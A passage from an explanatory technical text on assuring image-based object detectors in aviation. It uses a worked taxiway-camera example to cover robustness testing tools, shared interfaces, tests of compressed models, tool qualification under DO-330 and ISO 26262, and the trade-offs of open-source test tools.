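Fixed thresholds make products comparable and mean that small authorities do not have to judge every argument from scratch. They also protect against developers who argue for a conclusion they have already assumed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe.

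Fixed tests have failed as well. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce emissions during it. Developers of a detector could get a similar result without cheating. If a regulator prescribed one fog formula at five severity levels, developers could train on that formula and improve the score far more than the detector's performance in real fog.

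Even within aviation, a recall of 0.80 in mist may be enough for a camera that alerts two pilots but far too low for one that steers an aircraft without them. EASA (2026) therefore wants assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

The case for fixed numbers is strongest for the whole aircraft, where the consequences of a failure are clear. Under existing aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane's systems should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have to show how their design achieves this. Regulators could similarly fix the acceptable rate of dangerous failures for image-based systems and let developers derive the recall they need.

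They could also standardise the form of the evidence without setting the score a system must reach. Developers might have to set thresholds before testing, express fog as metres of visibility, and report confidence intervals and the score in clear air. An authority could then compare the taxiway camera with a rival product, even if the two had different thresholds, and ask why one threshold was lower.

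## Choosing, using and qualifying an open tool

Software produces most of the figures in an assurance case. If it blurs a picture less than its settings specify, or matches the detector's boxes to the wrong annotations, a recall of 0.86 can be wrong even though every step of the argument is sound. Even a correct figure for the tested model can be wrong for the one on the aircraft, because developers usually compress a network before installing it. The makers of the taxiway camera therefore have to choose suitable tools, check that they work, and repeat the important tests on the compressed detector.

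### What each tool is for

The choice of tool depends mainly on what the makers want to find out and how much of the model they can see. A plus sign in the table means a newer release may be available.

| Tool | What it tests | Access it needs | Output | Licence and release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRTK | Performance under weather, lighting and camera faults | Runs of the model | Altered images, and scores at each severity | Apache 2.0, 1.1.0+ | Realism still under study |
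| PerturbationDrive | Driving models, on stored images or in a simulator | Runs; the network itself for some effects | Scores, driving logs, failures to replay | MIT, 1.0.0+ | Severity levels have no physical unit |
| ART | Resistance to deliberate attacks | Runs or the whole network, depending on the attack | Images that cause errors | MIT, 1.20+ | A failed attack proves nothing |
| Foolbox | The smallest harmful change | Usually the whole network | An altered image and the size of the change | MIT, 3.3+ | Mainly for classifiers |
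| AIROBAS | Local robustness, by attacks and then proofs | The whole network | Robust, not robust or undecided, for each image | None stated in the readme | No tutorial on images |
| α,β-CROWN | Local robustness | The whole network | A proof, a counterexample or no answer in time | BSD, 2026 competition version | Small networks |
| Marabou | Local robustness | The whole network | A proof, a counterexample or no answer in time | BSD, 2.0+ | Even smaller networks |

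If a supplier delivers the detector as a sealed program, the makers can use only tools and attacks that require nothing more than running the model. MIT, BSD and Apache licences allow a company to use and modify the software in a commercial product, but exclude any warranty. Public code without a licence isn't open, so a company that wants to build on AIROBAS should find its licence terms before copying anything.

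NRTK's developers recommend it for early screening, comparing models and finding likely failures. They tell users to add representative operational data before a final deployment decision or for any safety-critical system, and they say the toolkit is not appropriate for regulatory certification. The makers of the taxiway camera can still use NRTK to decide what to film, but an authority would probably question a safety claim based on its scores alone.

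### Camera shake, from hazard to retest

All the numbers in this example are invented. The hazard is that the detector may miss a distant van because the aircraft's nose shakes on worn concrete, which badly blurs the van in the image.

To make camera shake a condition they can test, the makers bolt a gyroscope to the camera mount, taxi at all 20 airports and calculate how much the line of sight moves during each exposure. The standard deviation of this movement stays below 0.9 milliradians at 18 airports and reaches 1.5 milliradians at the other two. Each pixel covers 1 milliradian, so the largest standard deviation corresponds to a blur of 1.5 pixels.

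The team sets the threshold before anyone runs the detector on images blurred by camera shake. At a blur of 1.5 pixels, recall must be at least 0.90 for vehicles within 150 metres and, counted separately, for vehicles between 150 and 300 metres away. The team has 1,000 labelled vehicles in each group, each in a separate image. The detector must find at least 918 in each group for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 0.90.

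PerturbationDrive includes motion blur, but the makers can't compare its five levels with a gyroscope reading. NRTK's jitter setting is an angle, and the makers get the correct angle per pixel by entering a range of 100 metres and a ground distance of 0.1 metres per pixel. NRTK's *v1.0.0* also includes high-frequency vibration as one of eight operational risks with matching perturbations.

In checkmaite's tutorial, which runs without a graphics processor, the detector takes about 2.2 seconds per picture. At that speed, testing five blur levels on 2,000 pictures takes about six hours. Varying three settings with five values each would require 125 passes over the pictures and take more than six days, so the makers vary only the blur.

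| Blur in pixels | Nearby vehicles found, of 1,000 | Distant vehicles found, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 985 | 946 |
| 0.5 | 985 | 941 |
| 1.0 | 983 | 927 |
| 1.5 | 979 | 894 |
| 2.0 | 974 | 838 |

The detector passes for nearby vehicles but fails for distant ones at 1.5 pixels. Most of the additional misses are pale vans in front of pale buildings.

To check whether this weakness is real, the makers film distant vehicles on the worn taxiways, with the same mix of types and backgrounds, and keep frames in which the gyroscope recorded about 1.5 milliradians of shaking. The detector finds 340 of the 400 vehicles, a recall of 0.85, and again does worst on pale vans. Real shaking apparently harms detection somewhat more than simulated shaking, possibly because NRTK's jitter spreads light into a smooth blur, whereas a real camera may move in a single direction during a short exposure.

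A stiffer mount would reduce the shaking. A shorter exposure would reduce the smear but let in less light. The makers could also leave out the two airports or limit the taxiing speed there. They decide to retrain the detector on blurred pictures, because this requires no change to the aircraft. They create the training blur by shifting pictures along short random paths instead of using NRTK's formula, so the next sweep won't test the detector on exactly the alteration it was trained on.

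The new detector finds 931 distant vehicles at a blur of 1.5 pixels. Without blur it finds 938, eight fewer than before the retraining. On 400 new frames from the worn taxiways, none of them used in the retraining, it finds 376, a recall of 0.94 with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 0.96.

Retraining can change a detector's behaviour in every condition, so the makers also have to repeat their other tests. In new footage of real mist at 1,200 metres' visibility, the detector finds 422 of 500 vehicles, compared with 430 before, and passes because it needs at least 417. If it had found fewer than 417, the makers would have had to try another remedy, such as keeping the old detector and excluding the two airports.

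### Development, independent evaluation and updates

The same tool serves different purposes over the life of a system, and the images and settings have to change accordingly.

| | Early development | Independent evaluation | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses to fix | Decide whether the detector meets its requirements | Find anything that got worse |
| Who runs the tests | The developers | A separate team, a customer or an authority | The developers, with outside checks of major changes |
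| Images | Development footage | Footage the developers have never seen | A fixed set and some new footage |
| Alterations | Many kinds, in coarse steps | Those in the requirements, and some unknown to the developers | The same as last time, with the same settings |

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), by the TAID Working Group, a European defence group, accepts untidy code in early experiments, when speed matters most, and even discourages full test coverage at that point. But it recommends version numbers for code, models and data from the start, because gaps in these records cause more problems later.

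For independent evaluation, Durand and colleagues propose that a quality or certification team keep a separate set of images that the developers never see. The developers must also be able to show that none of those images were used in training. This is harder if they started from a network that someone else had trained on millions of images from the internet, and Durand and colleagues recommend tracing the data behind such networks too.

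An update can raise a detector's average score and still make it miss objects it used to find. Suppose the old version found 931 of 1,000 distant vehicles and the new one finds 933. The new version may find 40 vehicles that the old one missed and miss 38 that the old one found. If 30 of those 38 are fire trucks, the update makes the detector worse, so testers should compare the two versions vehicle by vehicle.

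Updates to the test tool need the same care. If the makers install a new version of NRTK and a new detector in the same week and the score drops, they can't tell which change caused it. They should run the old detector with the new tool first. Full sweeps take too long to run after every small code change, and the TAID Working Group advises keeping model training and evaluation separate from routine code checks for a similar reason. A reasonable compromise is to run a sweep over a few hundred fixed pictures each night and over the full set before each release.

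### How MAITE connects the JATIC tools

NRTK is part of a larger collection of tools from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, JATIC was needed because different defence programmes wrote their own test tools, with few guarantees that these were mature or would work together.

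Other tools in the collection cover different parts of a test. DataEval looks for duplicates, outliers and biases in a data set, and for differences between training and operational data. XAITK highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. IBM worked with the programme on HEART, an extension of ART for defence uses such as drones and surveillance, according to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. OpenTeams maintains checkmaite, which combines JATIC tools in one application.

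The tools can exchange data because they follow a shared set of interfaces called Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE), which has an MIT licence. MAITE defines five types of component:

- A dataset supplies single images, each with its right answer and notes such as the time of day.
- A data loader groups them into batches.
- An augmentation takes a batch and returns an altered one.
- A model takes images and returns predictions.
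- A metric compares predictions with right answers.

In a fog test of the taxiway camera, the augmentation would be NRTK's haze, the model would be the detector and the metric would be recall. The makers would write a short wrapper that passes images to the detector and returns its boxes in the agreed format. The wrapper doesn't need to reveal anything about the network, so a supplier could provide one for a sealed program. With four detectors, three data sets and five kinds of alteration, the makers would need 12 wrappers, one for each. If they wrote separate code for every combination, they would need 60 programs.

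A type checker, a program that reads code without running it, can confirm that a wrapper has the right functions and accepts the right kinds of data. It can't confirm that the numbers mean the right thing. For object detection, MAITE (2025) specifies each box by two opposite corners. Suppose a wrapper instead supplies one corner, the width and the height. A box that starts at (100, 50) and is 200 pixels wide and 120 high should be

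100, 50, 300, 170

but the wrapper returns 100, 50, 200, 120. This is also a valid box, only smaller, and its IoU with the right one is 7,000 ÷ 24,000, or 0.29. The metric would count a perfect detection as a miss, and the type checker would report no problem. The makers should therefore draw the boxes from a new wrapper on a few pictures and look at them.

### What to record

Someone else should be able to repeat a test years later and get the same result. For the sweep of camera shake, the record would include:

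- the detector's structure and weights, its confidence threshold, and a fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if the file does)
- the list of images and annotations, with fingerprints
- the versions of NRTK, pyBSM, MAITE, Python and every other library
- the name of each perturber and all its settings, with units, including defaults that nobody changed
- the random seeds
- the metric and its settings, such as the IoU threshold
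- the computer and its graphics processor
- the threshold, with the date on which the makers set it
- the result for every vehicle, as well as the totals

Durand and colleagues ask for much the same list for training, but for certification they consider it enough to keep the certification images and what is needed to rebuild the model. Developers who want European approval should keep the rest too, because EASA also examines how they trained the model.

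The seed alone may not be enough to reproduce random alterations, since a new library version can produce different random numbers from the same seed. MAITE lets an augmentation store the actual change with each image, such as the randomly chosen rotation angle.

The checkmaite tutorial contains small discrepancies that are easy to overlook. Its text describes a test set of four images, but the program reports loading three. It also describes the "step" setting as the number of versions to generate, but a step of 2 between 1 and 10 generates five, with blur widths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels. The first leaves the picture unchanged, so the test has a baseline and four levels of blur. According to a warning in the output, the metric ignores the least confident boxes when a picture has more than 100. This could change the score for a crowded picture.

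Old instructions can also stop working. NRTK has renamed several of its classes, so a configuration that refers to "StepPerturbImageFactory" needs editing before it will run. Version 0.5.0 of MAITE, from March 2024, broke compatibility with earlier versions, according to MAITE's *Changelog* (2025). A mismatch between two outside libraries stopped some of NRTK's own example notebooks from running until NRTK's *v1.0.3* fixed it. The best protection is to archive the whole environment in a container, which packages a program with the software it depends on. NRTK's *v1.0.1* adds a list of components and a digital signature to the project's containers.

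### Testing the model that flies

To fit a network onto an aircraft's computer, developers may merge layers, round the weights or remove some connections. Durand and colleagues warn that these changes can affect detection.

Rounding weights to 8 bits, for example, leaves 256 possible values. If the weights in a layer range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight can move by up to 0.004. Most of these shifts cancel out, but the remainder might lower a box's confidence score from 0.52 to 0.49, which removes the box if the threshold is 0.50.

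The damage may be much greater in mist than in clear air, because more vehicles score close to the threshold. Suppose rounding lowers scores by up to 0.03. If 1% of vehicles score between 0.50 and 0.53 in clear air and 8% do in mist, recall could fall by up to 0.01 in clear air and 0.08 in mist. Developers who compared the two versions only on clear pictures would conclude that the conversion was harmless.

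The makers therefore create the altered pictures once and save them without further compression. They have to save them with NRTK directly, because checkmaite keeps only the scores. They then run both versions of the detector on the same files, with the converted version running on the aircraft's computer, and compare the boxes one by one, as they would after any other update.

They also have to measure processing speed. At a recall of 0.80 and ten frames a second, the tracker takes about half a second to confirm a vehicle. If the aircraft's computer processes only five frames a second, that delay doubles, and the aircraft travels another 5 metres before the alert.

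### Tool qualification

If NRTK blurs pictures too much, the makers of a good detector may retrain it or exclude an airport unnecessarily. Only too little blur is dangerous, because a weak detector then passes the test. People are also less likely to investigate this fault, because a pass is the result they wanted.

Aviation engineers follow DO-330, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-215, to show that a tool is reliable enough for its role. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The makers could avoid qualifying NRTK by measuring the blur in every picture themselves, but few would do so for 10,000 pictures.

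The required effort depends on the harm a fault in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the aircraft software. Together these determine a tool qualification level, from 1 (the most demanding) to 5:

| What a faulty tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, if its results also justify skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
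| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

ED-324 is still a draft, so authorities may adapt this scheme for neural networks. If they apply it unchanged and the taxiway camera is at level C, NRTK needs tool qualification level 5 because it is a test tool. The program that converts the detector produces part of the aircraft's software, so it needs tool qualification level 3 unless the makers verify its output.

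NRTK's role changes if the makers also use it to create training pictures, which its developers list among its suitable uses, because a fault in the blur could then affect the detector's weights. Tests with real footage or a different tool could reveal this, but tests with the same faulty blur probably wouldn't, because the detector would have learned to cope with that blur.

At level 5, the users of a tool write down what they need it to do and show that it does so on their own computers. They don't need any records from its developers. At level 4 and the stricter levels, they also need evidence of how the tool was developed, starting with written requirements for the tool itself. Few open projects could supply this evidence.

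The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses a similar scheme. Engineers assess whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely someone is to notice. These two judgments set the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3, and level 1 requires no qualification. Suppose a carmaker's only test of lane keeping in rain uses PerturbationDrive, and nobody looks at the altered frames. A fault would probably go unnoticed, so the tool would be at level 3. If engineers also drove the car in real rain and compared the results, they would be more likely to notice a fault, and the level could be lower.

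For levels 2 and 3, the standard offers four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its developers worked, validation of the tool itself, or development under a safety standard. For the most critical functions, it favours the last two. Someone who downloads a finished tool can't change how it was developed, so in practice only validation is left.

### Checking a tool against known answers

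To validate a tool, users run it on cases where they already know the correct result. The makers can calculate all of these by hand:

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Jitter of 1.5 pixels, on stripes that repeat every ten pixels | 64% of the contrast remains |
| Fog at 800 metres' visibility with a brightness of 200, over a tyre 200 metres away with a brightness of 30 | The tyre's brightness rises to 120 |
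| A box of 100 by 50 pixels, shifted sideways by 20 pixels | IoU of 0.67 |
| A detector from whose output the testers delete every tenth correct box | Recall falls by a tenth |
| The two-pixel network with a threshold of 5.8 | The verifier proves the property |
| The same network with a threshold of 6.5 | The verifier finds a counterexample, such as x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3 |

The jitter case would expose the misprint that pyBSM's developers found in a published equation, because using π instead of π² would leave 87% of the contrast. The test with deleted boxes checks the whole chain at once, including the wrappers and the metric.

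An engineer can also program the jitter formula separately in a few lines and compare the results with the tool's on 100 real pictures. The comparison should include unusual inputs. A setting of zero should leave the picture unchanged, and a distance map of the wrong size should stop the program with an error. The makers have to repeat all of this whenever they update the tool.

These cases would catch a programming mistake, but they don't show whether the formula imitates mist well. The makers still need to compare its results with real pictures.

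### JATIC Maturity Level I

People could mistake NRTK's JATIC maturity label for a qualification. According to NRTK's *v1.0.4*, this release meets the requirements of JATIC Maturity Level I under version 1.0 of the programme's standards. The release before it had the same label. NRTK's *Steps of the Release Process* requires the label on every release that has reached Level I and forbids it on any that has not. Users of 1.1.0 should therefore look for the label in that release's notes.

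The changes in the labelled releases suggest that the level covers software development practices. The developers scheduled nightly tests for mature releases, marked the tests of required features, documented the minimum hardware and added scans for security weaknesses. These changes are good evidence of orderly development, and a good reason to prefer NRTK to a script published with a paper and then abandoned.

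The label doesn't show that the altered pictures are realistic. In February 2026, NRTK's developers listed algorithm correctness and reproducibility of results as verified, but realism, comparison with real-world data and independent validation as still in progress. The label doesn't rule out faults either. Version 1.0.4 corrected an error in a dataset wrapper that could give images the wrong names, and the labelled version 1.0.3 presumably contained it. A tester who looked up the worst result by name could have opened a picture of a different vehicle.

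The label also does not replace qualification under DO-330, which applies to one tool in one role on one project. The makers could cite the developers' tests as supporting evidence, but they would still have to run their own known cases.

### Arguments for and against openness

Public code makes errors easier to find. Anyone can check NRTK's haze formula or calculate that pyBSM's example drone camera has the wrong aperture. Users of a closed tool would see only that the pictures looked plausible. Without buying a licence, an authority can also install the version that the system's makers used, rerun their sweep and try settings they left out.

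The usual objection to open tools is that nobody guarantees their maintenance. Airliners often stay in service for more than 20 years, while the second phase of Kitware's JATIC work on NRTK and XAITK was a one-year award of $2.2 million. The final release of nrtk-jatic, a companion package to NRTK, was *v0.5.0*. It came with a warning that the package would no longer load after May 1, 2025, and users had to switch to NRTK.

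Companies also discontinue commercial tools, and customers usually can't take over the maintenance as they can with an open tool. The developers of Albumentations stopped maintaining it in 2025 in favour of a successor with a stricter licence. A separate version now exists to support NRTK, and PyPI's *recent updates for nrtk-albumentations* (2026) dates its release 2.3.0 to May 25, 2026. Somebody has to pay for such work, so the makers of the taxiway camera should budget for an engineer who can repair their archived copy of each tool.

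Missing development records are a more serious disadvantage for tools that need qualification above level 5. Commercial suppliers often sell a qualification kit with the necessary documents and test cases. For a converter that produces aircraft software, buying such a kit may cost less than reconstructing an open project's history. For a test tool at level 5, the makers can do the validation themselves, and if they publish their known cases, the next company can reuse them.

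Developers can also tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. A team that runs the same fog sweep every week and keeps whichever detector scores best will gradually select detectors that suit that particular fog. Closed tools have this problem too if developers can run them often enough.

The standard reply is to hold some perturbations back. The tool stays public, but an independent evaluator chooses part of the test after the developers have frozen the detector. The evaluator might use different settings, a fog formula from another library, or an effect that wasn't on the developers' list, such as dead insects on the lens. Suppose these are the recalls at 1,200 metres' visibility:

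| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Public fog test | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Held-back fog test | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The new detector improves on the old one by 0.08 in the public test but is slightly worse with the held-back fog. Most of the gain was probably specific to the public formula.

If a test is kept secret, the makers can't check in advance whether it is fair, and the evaluator could adjust it after seeing the results. The evaluator can address both problems by publishing a fingerprint of the test files beforehand and releasing the files afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the files haven't changed, and the makers can object if, say, the fog hid vehicles completely. Once the files are public, developers can train on them, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next detector. The evaluator can also use footage of real mist filmed after the makers have frozen the detector,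 since the detector can't have been trained on it.
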